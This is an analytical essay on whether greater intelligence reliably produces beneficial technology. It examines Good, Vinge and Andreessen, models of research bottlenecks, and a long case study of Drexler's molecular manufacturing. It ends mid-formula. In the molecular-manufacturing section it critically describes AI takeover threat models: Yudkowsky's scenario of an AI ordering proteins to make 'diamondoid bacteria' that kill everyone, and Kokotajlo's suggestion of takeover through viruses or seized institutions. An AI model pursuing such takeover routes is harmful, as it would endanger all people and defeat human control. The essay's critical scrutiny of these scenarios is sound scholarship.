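# Does greater intelligence reliably produce beneficial technology?

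## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Many writers on technology argue or assume that smarter agents will invent better technology and that better technology will make a better future. The agents may be machines, or people enhanced by drugs, implants or genetic changes. Writers on artificial intelligence usually add that a machine smart enough to design machines would build smarter successors, which would speed up invention. Together, these claims suggest a simple policy of building intelligence first and leaving the remaining problems to it.

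The claim that greater intelligence reliably produces beneficial technology depends on four steps. First, someone has to discover how to make a new technology. Second, someone has to build it and get it into use. Third, whoever controls it has to have worthwhile goals. Fourth, its benefits have to outweigh its harms, which may not happen even if the first three steps succeed.

### The claim in its proponents' words

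The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

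People who repeat the passage sometimes leave out the condition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ends the quotation at "make", with a full stop, although MIRI has warned for much of its existence that people could lose control of advanced AI. With the condition included, the promise depends on the machine's disposition towards people as well as its intelligence. Six years earlier, Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) argued that once machines took over the problems of science and technology, the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the matter. The important thing, it said, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

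Almost three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected progress to become "much more rapid" once greater-than-human minds drove it, because those minds could create still better ones in even less time. He named four routes to such minds: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quoted Good's condition in full but did not believe it could hold. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought the world after such a change could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities. Both Good and Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would bring very fast invention, but neither argued that ability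 alone would lead to good results.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, comes much closer to saying so. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and writes that it "makes everything better". He holds that everything good is "downstream of growth", which can come from more people, more natural resources or technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source of growth. Technology needs ideas and the power to carry them out, so he considers intelligence and energy the two basic resources. He also borrows the "Law of Accelerating Returns" from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, paraphrasing it as a tendency of technological advances to feed on themselves and speed up further advances. This version of the law does not include the inventors'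 intelligence as a factor.

Andreessen supports the claim with a list of problems and the inventions that addressed them: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics, and others. The list is good evidence that invention can solve serious problems, but much weaker evidence about intelligence, because he doesn't compare smarter inventors with less smart ones. He also chose every item for its success, so we can't tell from the list how often invention fails or does damage.

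### Three meanings of "more intelligence"

"More intelligence" can mean different things, and what supports the claim under one meaning may not support it under another.

Intelligence ordinarily means a single system's ability to reason, learn and solve problems. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of this idea.

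Cognitive labour is the total amount of thinking work that gets done. It grows when thinkers become smarter, but also when there are more of them or they think faster. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a mediocre program has a great deal of cognitive labour but no brilliant workers. Vinge similarly distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at very high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which would take a better kind of mind. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If he was right, no quantity of thinking can replace certain improvements in its quality. A single genius also cannot replace many workers on a task such as examining every patient in a country.

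Some writers define intelligence even more broadly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Under that definition an army or a corporation can be highly intelligent, and Andreessen calls the market economy "a form of intelligence". But if "A is more intelligent than B" simply means that A can achieve more goals in more circumstances, then "more intelligent agents achieve more" is true by definition, like "taller people have more height", and no observation could support it or count against it. The definition also leaves open whose goals the agent achieves and whether they are good, so a fraud ring that gets better at emptying pensioners' accounts has become more intelligent in this sense.

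People can go wrong by accepting the claim under the broad definition of intelligence and then applying it under the ordinary one. Andreessen writes that smart societies outperform less smart ones on virtually every measure. This is nearly true by definition if "smart" means good at getting what a society is after. If it means that the citizens reason better, the claim is substantive, and supporting it requires data that separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of wealth, schooling and stable government. A reader who accepts the first version may conclude that a machine with excellent reasoning will bring about progress, but that conclusion requires some account of how one system's reasoning produces results in the world. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, took foundries, test stands and tax revenue as well as superb reasoning.

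### Two models of what limits progress

The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes two models of how much individual reasoning contributes to such results. He presents them as the ends of a spectrum, with most real opinions in between.

The view at one end may be called the cognition model. In this view, individual human cognition is by far the main driver of technological progress and also its main bottleneck, meaning the input that limits progress however much the others grow. Once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, the bottleneck disappears, and the economy could double in months or weeks. Vinding places Good and Vinge near this end.

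The economy model, which Vinding prefers, is at the other end. In this model, progress comes from a whole economy of tools, skills and institutions, and human thinking is one important part among many. He suggests that if the world of 1950 had lost combustion engines or telecommunications, growth would have turned negative until people had reinvented them and put them back into wide use, even though engineers would have been as clever as before. In this model, smarter software brings further growth at roughly familiar rates, because manufacturing capacity and energy still limit growth.

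Vinding argues from history that human brains are no bigger or more advanced than they were 20,000 years ago, while technology has changed beyond recognition. Andreessen's manifesto opens with similar evidence from the writer Marian Tupy, who notes that our species foraged for about 290,000 of its 300,000 years and that living standards took off only in the eighteenth century. If individual intelligence barely changed over that time, it cannot explain when the take-off came. The number of thinkers, however, grew enormously, so the record fits the idea that more cognitive labour speeds up progress. It provides little evidence about what much smarter individuals would do, since there were none to observe.

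Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, cites a more recent example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Naam argued in 2010 that greater-than-human intelligences already exist as groups of people working together through software and vast stores of recorded knowledge. The chipmaker Intel designs its processors on computers, and faster processors make those computers better at designing the next generation. This self-improvement loop closely resembles Good's, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding concludes more generally that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon be limited by hardware production and energy.

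Intel's history shows that a self-improving loop need not run away. But it is limited evidence against the cognition model, because people still did an essential part of the thinking at Intel, and according to the model, people are what holds the loop back. A fair test would need a loop that doesn't depend on human thinking.

The best reply to the economy model is that the tools and institutions Vinding lists beside cognition are themselves the accumulated product of cognition. Chimpanzees live on the same planet, with the same ores in the ground, but they have no industry. Humans have brains roughly three times as large. Another increase of that size might open up possibilities as remote from us as a steelworks is from a chimpanzee. Vinge described a mechanism for this. Animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection can, whereas humans try out "what if's" in their heads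 and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speed would make a similar jump.

In a separate essay, *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding answers that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is a step from zero to one. Humans acquired symbolic language and a strong tendency to learn from one another and cooperate, which let them build up knowledge over generations. A species can go only once from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets, and whatever comes later refines theory that already works. He also points out that chimpanzees beat humans at some tests of working memory, so the difference isn't that humans are better at everything.

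This answer seriously weakens the analogy, which was the main reason to expect the next step to be as large as the last. Later steps could still be large, since writing and experimental science both came long after language and each changed a great deal. The reply shows that a modern economy required human cognition. It does not show what additional cognition would add to today's economy, with its existing factories, laboratories and laws, and that may well differ from one field to another.

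### Four steps, and one vaccine

Greater intelligence produces a better outcome only if four conditions are all met: discovery, use, aims and net benefit. Andreessen leaves out most of these when he writes, "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines." Suppose a new virus is spreading and a very capable AI system joins the effort against it.

Discovery means finding out how to make a vaccine that works. The system might propose an excellent candidate within an afternoon, but whether it protects people depends on how human bodies respond, which researchers learn by vaccinating volunteers and waiting. Discovery therefore includes testing as well as having ideas, and the balance between the two matters a great deal for forecasts of medical progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for example, thinks AI could fit up to a century of that progress into about ten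 years.

Use covers everything between a vaccine that works and a population that has received it. Regulators must approve the vaccine, factories must fill the vials, lorries must keep them cold, and people must agree to the injection. This spread from invention to widespread, effective use is called diffusion. Vinge thought competition would ensure it, because any country or firm that forbade a useful advance in automation would only let someone else get it first. Nuclear fission, which Andreessen regards as a ready source of almost unlimited clean energy, is a counterexample. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand plants by the year 2000, which the country did not build even though it knew how.

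In his more recent remarks he gives this step more weight. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation about AI and the American economy, he warns that many of the largest barriers to progress are institutional ones in regulation, policy and infrastructure. According to the summary of a podcast interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), the "messy reality of 8 billion people" makes change slower than either utopians or doomers expect. Clever planning sometimes removes such barriers, as an optimist can reply, but it can't be relied on to win over a hesitant parent or a hostile legislature.

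Aims are what the people or machines in control are trying to do. Somebody decides which disease to work on, who gets the first doses and at what price. A government could keep the vaccine for its supporters, and a group with the same biological skill could set out to make the virus worse. Greater ability makes an agent more effective at pursuing its aims, but it would improve the aims themselves only if intelligence and good goals tended to go together. Philosophers who accept the orthogonality thesis deny that they do, holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Good's condition belongs at this step.

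Net benefit is what remains after subtracting the harms, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Well-meaning people can fail at this step. A vaccine with a rare but serious side effect may injure more young adults than the disease would have, and methods that a laboratory develops for a good purpose may later help someone with a bad one. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the other 98 per cent goes to society. That is a strong point against the suspicion that inventors keep all the gains, but the finding covers only how the gains are shared and doesn't account for injuries, pollution or weapons.

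### Why "reliably" is a strong word

All four steps must succeed, so the whole process is less reliable than any single step. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. All four would then succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For all four to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

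Greater intelligence *often* produces beneficial technology if the chain holds in many cases, and Andreessen's list gives some support for that. It does so *on average* if the total gains exceed the total losses. Both can be true even if greater intelligence doesn't *reliably* produce beneficial technology. Suppose that nine out of ten new technologies bring a gain of 10 units each, and the tenth brings a loss of 80. Most of them are beneficial and the average is a gain of 1 unit, but anyone who relied on the tenth would have made a bad mistake.

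"Reliably" means that people can count on the benefit in all the conditions they are likely to meet, including conditions unlike those of the past. A record of successes supports the claim only if the record also includes failures and there is reason to think the next case will resemble the earlier ones. Both requirements are hard to meet for minds that nobody has built yet. Averages also mislead when a loss is permanent, because they assume that later gains can make up for it. Good's two outcomes of 1959, utopia and extermination, are the extreme case. A valuable enough utopia would make the average look attractive at almost any odds of extermination, even though extermination would rule out a second attempt.

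## Molecular manufacturing: does a smarter designer make it buildable?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which tiny machines hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a machine or demonstrated a path to one, but it is a common example of what a superintelligence would invent. It is a good test of the discovery step because scientists already know the relevant laws of physics. If intelligence and those laws were enough, little would prevent people from building it.

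### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. They choose the temperature, pressure and ingredients so that the product they want forms more readily than others. In Drexler's alternative, mechanosynthesis, a device carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces Drexler's sketch of a single assembly step. A tool holding a small carbon molecule by a double bond moves up to the workpiece, and the molecule bonds to it. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond and pulls away to break the other. The carbon stays on the workpiece, and the tool returns for more carbon.

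*Engines of Creation* describes hypothetical "assemblers" that could repeat such steps to build almost anything, including copies of themselves, so their number could grow exponentially. Drexler expected them to end pollution from manufacturing, extend human life enormously and open the solar system to settlement. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", he also warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. His later design, in *Nanosystems*, looks more like an ordinary factory shrunk to the size of a desktop appliance. It has no free-roaming robots; computers control it, conveyors move the parts, and larger devices join small parts into bigger ones.

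Drexler's claims about output and accuracy distinguish this design from a laboratory demonstration. He argues that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory of such parts would produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. He also calculates that a tool could carry out more than a million reactions a second, with an error rate as low as a computer switch's.

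### How it became a job for a superintelligence

In the mid-1990s Drexler gave 2015 as a ballpark date for molecular manufacturing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, guessed in 1999 that it would arrive no later than 2010. When human researchers fell behind these dates, those who still believed in the idea expected a much smarter inventor to achieve it.

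In Yudkowsky's version, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. Someone who doesn't know the purpose mixes the proteins, which form a crude first factory. That factory builds better machines, ending with "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents the plan as a lower bound on how well a real superintelligence would do.

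In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes the more general argument that people can foresee some technologies long before they can build them, by studying them with simulation and established physical laws. He takes this method, and its name "theoretical applied science", from Drexler. Elsewhere he puts advanced molecular manufacturing first in a list of theoretically possible technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. The claim that a technology could be developed quickly is much stronger than the claim that it is theoretically possible, and the chemists and physicists who examined Drexler's proposal mostly argued about the gap between the two.

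### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He admired *Engines of Creation* and said that reading it had got him started in nanotechnology. But in *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that assemblers could never work, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and the "fingers" needed to control each atom would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. The Foresight Institute, Drexler's own organisation, quotes him as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

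Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms together, so the machines would not need to hold each atom. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. So do ribosomes, the structures in which cells build proteins.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it posed a dilemma. If the assembler works like an enzyme, it needs water and can't make anything chemically unstable in water. Biology makes wood and bone, he pointed out, but not steel or silicon crystals. If the assembler works without water, it depends on chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He also asked how such a machine would detect damaged tools and correct its errors.

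Drexler replied that the machine's chemistry would take place without a solvent. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as random motion does in a liquid, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart until the right moment. He treated error correction as an engineering problem, which engineers handle in ordinary factories with spare capacity and computer control. If a set-up gave the wrong product, the designer could change the set-up or choose a different product.

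In his last letter, Smalley attacked that final concession. Pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one, because all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their motions. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably through positioning alone.

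Drexler had the better argument about fingers, and Smalley's claim about water was too strong. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusion but none would endorse his claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger. Drexler conceded that some products may be out of reach, and neither man could say how many reactions would remain. The only way to find out is to try the reactions, and almost nobody had tried them by 2003.

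### The National Research Council's review

In the same year, the US Congress asked for an assessment of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council concluded in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) that it already is. In self-assembly, molecules form stable arrangements without anyone guiding them, and industry uses the process to make membranes and simple medical sensors.

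Simple self-assembly struggles with complex objects because it cannot correct errors, and each added part raises the chance of a fault. If each joint fails once in a thousand times, an object with ten thousand joints would come out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories overcome this by sorting and purifying their components as they go.

The committee also examined Drexler's more ambitious proposal. It found that his arguments used accepted science but concerned machines that nobody could yet build, and it had few experiments to judge them by. The committee observed that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

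For comparison, the committee cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space by rocket and studies of "space elevators" that would hang from cables of carbon nanotubes. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's work, but nobody has built a space elevator. Sound calculations supported both ideas, and a reader in 1903 or 2006 could not have known from the calculations alone which would succeed.

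### What laboratories have managed

The experimental record begins with a success in 1990, when researchers at IBM used the needle-like tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to slide xenon atoms across a metal surface and spell out the company's initials. They worked at about four degrees above absolute zero. Many of the experiments that the National Research Council reviewed similarly placed metal atoms on very smooth metal, where the bonds are so weak that the pattern survives only at cryogenic temperatures.

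Strong bonds, like those in diamond, are harder to work with. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used an electric current from the tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The resulting pattern is stable at room temperature and above, and Australian researchers later used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The tip only clears a space, which ordinary chemistry then fills. In 2003, however, another team moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone.

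Several of these results come from *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a survey by a pseudonymous computational physicist. Its main subject is the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures under program control, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and sell factories by 2030.

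Nearly all its members were theorists. The one experimental team belonged to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, who had criticised Drexler-style proposals in 2004 and then agreed to try one. He told titotal that his team worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurred images of its surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, the experimenter can often restore it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is much harder, so the experimenter has to repair the tip on a metal sample and then bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. Without a clear image nobody can tell whether a carbon atom has landed in the right place, so the team changed to silicon and made a mechanical switch out of surface atoms.

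Moriarty said in 2023 that, 33 years after the xenon-atom experiment, nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers could push, pull and slide atoms across a surface, but routinely picking one up and putting it down again was much harder. The work was also far slower than Drexler's million reactions a second. "Nanocars", single four-wheeled molecules that researchers drive with a microscope tip, reached about 300 nanometres an hour, a speed at which crossing a finger would take eight years.

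titotal concludes that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" by 2023, although at least two private companies were reportedly still pursuing it. The Collaboration had less money than it wanted, and most promising research programmes fail, so the outcome is weak evidence that the technology is impossible. It is better evidence about where the difficulty lay. The theorists had spent years comparing tool designs for a surface that the experimenters could hardly see.

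Greater intelligence would have helped with some of this. Moriarty was already warning in 2004 about the hours that experimenters lose to bad tips, and a designer who combined his knowledge with the theorists' skill might have started with silicon, which would have saved years. But the designer would still have needed the microscope to learn whether the reaction worked.

### Why simulation doesn't replace the experiment

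An optimist may hope that a superintelligence would run the experiments on a computer instead of with a microscope, though exact simulation is difficult. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, contains nearly all the physics a chemist needs, but the electrons repel one another, so an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions at once.

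Suppose a program describes space with 10 points in each of three directions. Describing one electron then takes 10³ numbers, two take 10⁶, and *N* electrons take 10³ᴺ. A single pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, the smallest unit of table salt, has 28 electrons. Describing them would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for any ordinary computer to store.

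Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each region instead of following each electron separately. In a typical version, computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. With GW, a method that is more accurate for some electronic properties, it grows as the fourth power. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with density functional theory and 100 minutes with GW, then one for 10,000 electrons takes about two years with density functional theory and 19,000 years with GW. Even GW has been about 8% off in estimating the band gap of diamond, the range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have.

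Small errors in calculated energies matter in molecular manufacturing because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold, and common approximations often produce errors of that size. Suppose a simulation predicts that a tool will carry out the wrong reaction once in a million attempts. If the barrier to that reaction is 0.1 electronvolts lower than calculated, the tool will fail about once in 20,000 attempts, and an object with a billion parts will contain about 50,000 faults instead of the expected 1,000.

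In one case from the Collaboration's own work, two simulations disagreed. The theorists designed a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Such a tool has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond, which titotal compares to a bricklayer gluing a hand to each brick and ripping it free. In the simulation the carbon pair bonded readily to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, taking the pair with it required less energy than leaving it behind. A version with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. Two tools that met could also fuse, and a tool could spoil itself by tearing hydrogen off its neighbour.

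A later paper by the same programme used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal finds this surprising but doesn't claim to know that it is wrong. It may be right, since the outcome depends on the vibrations of the atoms as well as the energies of the fixed structures. The tool's success rate can't be both 20% and 100%, and nobody has built the tool to find out which is closer.

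People who expect more from simulation reply that nobody needs an exact solution. Predicting how a protein folds also looked hopeless in theory, but the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of most proteins very well. This is a fair reply to the argument that a problem is unsolvable because its worst cases are. However, AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Mechanosynthesis has almost no experimental results to learn from, so an AI would first have to produce them to succeed the same way.

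A simulation also requires an accurate description of the tool tip and the sample, which more computing power does not provide. In the calculations, every tip has a perfect, known shape, but a real tip has whatever shape its last collision left, and the sample may contain impurities that nobody recorded.

Simulation is still useful. Researchers use it to screen thousands of candidate materials, which leaves far fewer to make and test. A superintelligence could surely do this better than people, and find better approximations too, so it would need fewer experiments for each success. How much time that saves depends on how long the remaining experiments take.

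### Living cells as proof

Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, and Drexler's supporters have always been able to cite them as a working example. Every cell contains machines that build other machines out of molecules, and bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour under good conditions.

Cells prove that self-copying molecular machinery can exist, but they are much weaker evidence for Drexler's design, whose advantages come from stiffness. A stiff machine can hold a molecule still enough to target one atom rather than its neighbour, while heat keeps the soft machinery of a cell in constant motion. Muireall, a commenter on titotal's investigation, argued that designers who give up diamond-like stiffness will end up with something close to biology, in which molecules arrive by drifting, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the system needs constant repair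 and recycling. Such machines could be very useful or very dangerous, but they wouldn't have the speed and reliability that Drexler calculated.

A more ambitious reply treats biology as a starting point. Drexler and Yudkowsky imagine proteins or other soft molecules building a first generation of tools, which then build stiffer ones. The National Research Council found some support for this route. Researchers had altered enzymes to work outside the normal conditions of life, and had made short, rigid molecules that might serve as building blocks. Part of the machinery of photosynthesis counts against Smalley's claim about water, because it works at a boundary with a very strong electric field rather than in ordinary watery surroundings.

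Progress on this approach has been more encouraging than progress on diamond. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up a molecule and sets it down elsewhere when the acidity changes. Others have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. But titotal doubts that starting with biology would solve the problems of the second stage. The stiff tools would still tend to stick to one another, and a computer-controlled arm may hold them more steadily than a wobbling protein can. Nobody has yet shown how to get from soft machines to stiff ones.

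### Four claims that people run together

"A superintelligence could build molecular factories" may mean that physics permits them, that there is a way to build them starting from present tools, that a superintelligence would find that way, or that it would do so quickly. Each claim needs more support than the one before. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went through almost exactly these claims in his 2023 replies to titotal, and the discussion showed that the two agreed on more than it had seemed.

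Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying, general-purpose factory of diamond-like material is physically possible at about 80%. titotal put it between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process. When any material was allowed, both put the chance at around 95%, but titotal was answering a less demanding question, whether anything self-copying could be more impressive than bacteria and viruses.

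Kokotajlo asked whether a path to the factory exists by imagining a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to build it. He thought such an empire could "of course" build the factory if it is possible at all, and titotal agreed that this was almost certain. The thought experiment is helpful because it removes every limit on resources, but it therefore can't show whether anyone with a single planet would have enough resources to follow such a path.

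The next question was what would limit a million superintelligences that tried it here. Kokotajlo answered that "genius insights" would come easily to them, and he was torn between experimental data and computing power as the main constraint. titotal expected it to be experiments. So neither the optimist nor the sceptic expected insight to be the bottleneck. If they are right, making each designer smarter still would help little unless it also reduced the number of experiments or the amount of computing needed.

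They disagreed most about speed. Kokotajlo asked whether the work would take a few years or less. He put the chance of some sort of very powerful molecular factory at about 50%, and of one made of diamond-like material at about 5%, but admitted he had more or less invented the number. titotal objected that experiments which depend on people go at a human pace, and that people would also have to build any automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people would only do physical tasks for the machines, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might build such a laboratory in less than a year or in a couple of years, and in a few years at most. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, the work would take at least 60 years, if it ever succeeded. A model can at least make precise how experimental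 delays limit the speed of research, but neither of them had measurements to put into one.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to achieve it. Failing to guess the method is therefore poor evidence against a technology, and his view could be right even if Yudkowsky's particular plan doesn't work. But people remember the example of flight because it succeeded. Fusion power, which titotal mentions, had well-understood physics but remained an estimated twenty years away for over three decades.

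Many people who worry about AI say that their argument never depended on molecular manufacturing. A hostile system might use an engineered virus or gain control of existing weapons and institutions, and Kokotajlo said that if molecular factories took ten years or more, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. This reply is sound as far as the general danger goes. Yudkowsky has since switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people focus on the missing chemistry. Still, when someone repeatedly offers an example as a minimum of what is possible and it turns out to be doubtful, listeners should trust that person's other minimums a little less.

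### Bostrom's conjecture and Nordmann's objection

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a precise version of the idea that if physics permits a technology, building it is only a matter of time. He conjectures that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and with the limits of available materials.

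The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so if some improved form of biology could make everything that a diamond factory would, the conjecture could be true even if nobody ever built the factory. Bostrom says it could be false if a technology were so difficult that even unlimited effort would never reach it, or if people were able to develop it but never did. *Technological completion conjecture*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a bolder version that drops the words "important" and "basic" and says humanity would obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow.

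Molecular manufacturing can't confirm the conjecture until somebody builds it, and no failure can refute the conjecture, because a believer can always say that the work isn't finished. The conjecture gives no date and doesn't mention intelligence, so it doesn't support the claims that a superintelligence would find the path or find it fast. It also doesn't imply that the results will be good. Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it, and he prefers "technological development" to "progress" because greater capability need not make things better.

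In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to arguments that introduce such a possibility with an "if", then drop the condition and start planning for it. One of his examples is that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies.

Nordmann thinks this happens partly because writers on nanotechnology often assume that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible. Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. He also argues that ethical attention is scarce, so people who give it to incredible futures have less for current technologies. The blog post *Against nanoethics* draws the same lesson for molecular nanotechnology and describes the wasted attention as an opportunity cost.

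He holds up the global warming debate as a better model, because people first asked whether the trend was real and then what they could do about it. For Yudkowsky's scenario, that would mean asking what experiments support each stage before asking how to defend against the last one. Most of the stages have no experimental support.

Critics of Nordmann can fairly answer that some unlikely events are bad enough to deserve preparation. A household buys fire insurance without believing that its house will burn down. But insurance premiums depend on how likely a fire is, which is consistent with Nordmann's main point. He objects to giving a possible disaster as much attention as a certain one without asking how likely it is. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position, holding that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology as long as those who speculate make clear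 what kind of knowledge they are relying on.

One of Nordmann's own examples shows the limits of his objection. He criticised Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as inferring "we must take it seriously" from "we can't be sure it's impossible". In 2007 the same criticism seemed to fit artificial intelligence and molecular factories about equally well. Since then artificial intelligence has advanced greatly, while published attempts to build with diamond, up to 2023 at least, had stalled at imaging its surface clearly.

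## How much faster research can go: a model with numbers

Even if experiments rather than insight limit work such as molecular manufacturing, smarter researchers might still speed it up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model for estimating the size of such speedups, given a few facts about the field.

He took the question from Dario Amodei, who proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more of a given outcome people get when the thinkers working on it become smarter and all else stays fixed.

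### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to find a harmful mutation, work out the structure of the protein it affects, look for a compound that disrupts the protein, and test the compound. People do some of these tasks and machines do others. Machines here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI systems.

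In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) says that predicting what AI will do for a field requires knowing what share of the field's tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly progress on one task depends on progress on the others.

The last question is about complementarity. Two inputs are complements when having more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other, just as extra engines don't make up for a missing wing. They are substitutes when one can easily replace the other. Jones assumes that research tasks are complements and uses a parameter, θ (theta), to set how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

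The parameter θ determines how the model averages task results to get the overall rate of progress. At θ = 1 it uses the ordinary average, so an excellent result on one task makes up for a poor result on another. As θ falls, poor results count for more, until in the extreme case the worst result alone determines the rate. Most of his examples use θ = −1, the harmonic mean, which also gives a car's average speed over equal distances. A car that drives half its route at 50 km/h can average at most 100 km/h, however fast it covers the other half.

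### The formula

A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. The rate of progress is then:

g = A × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

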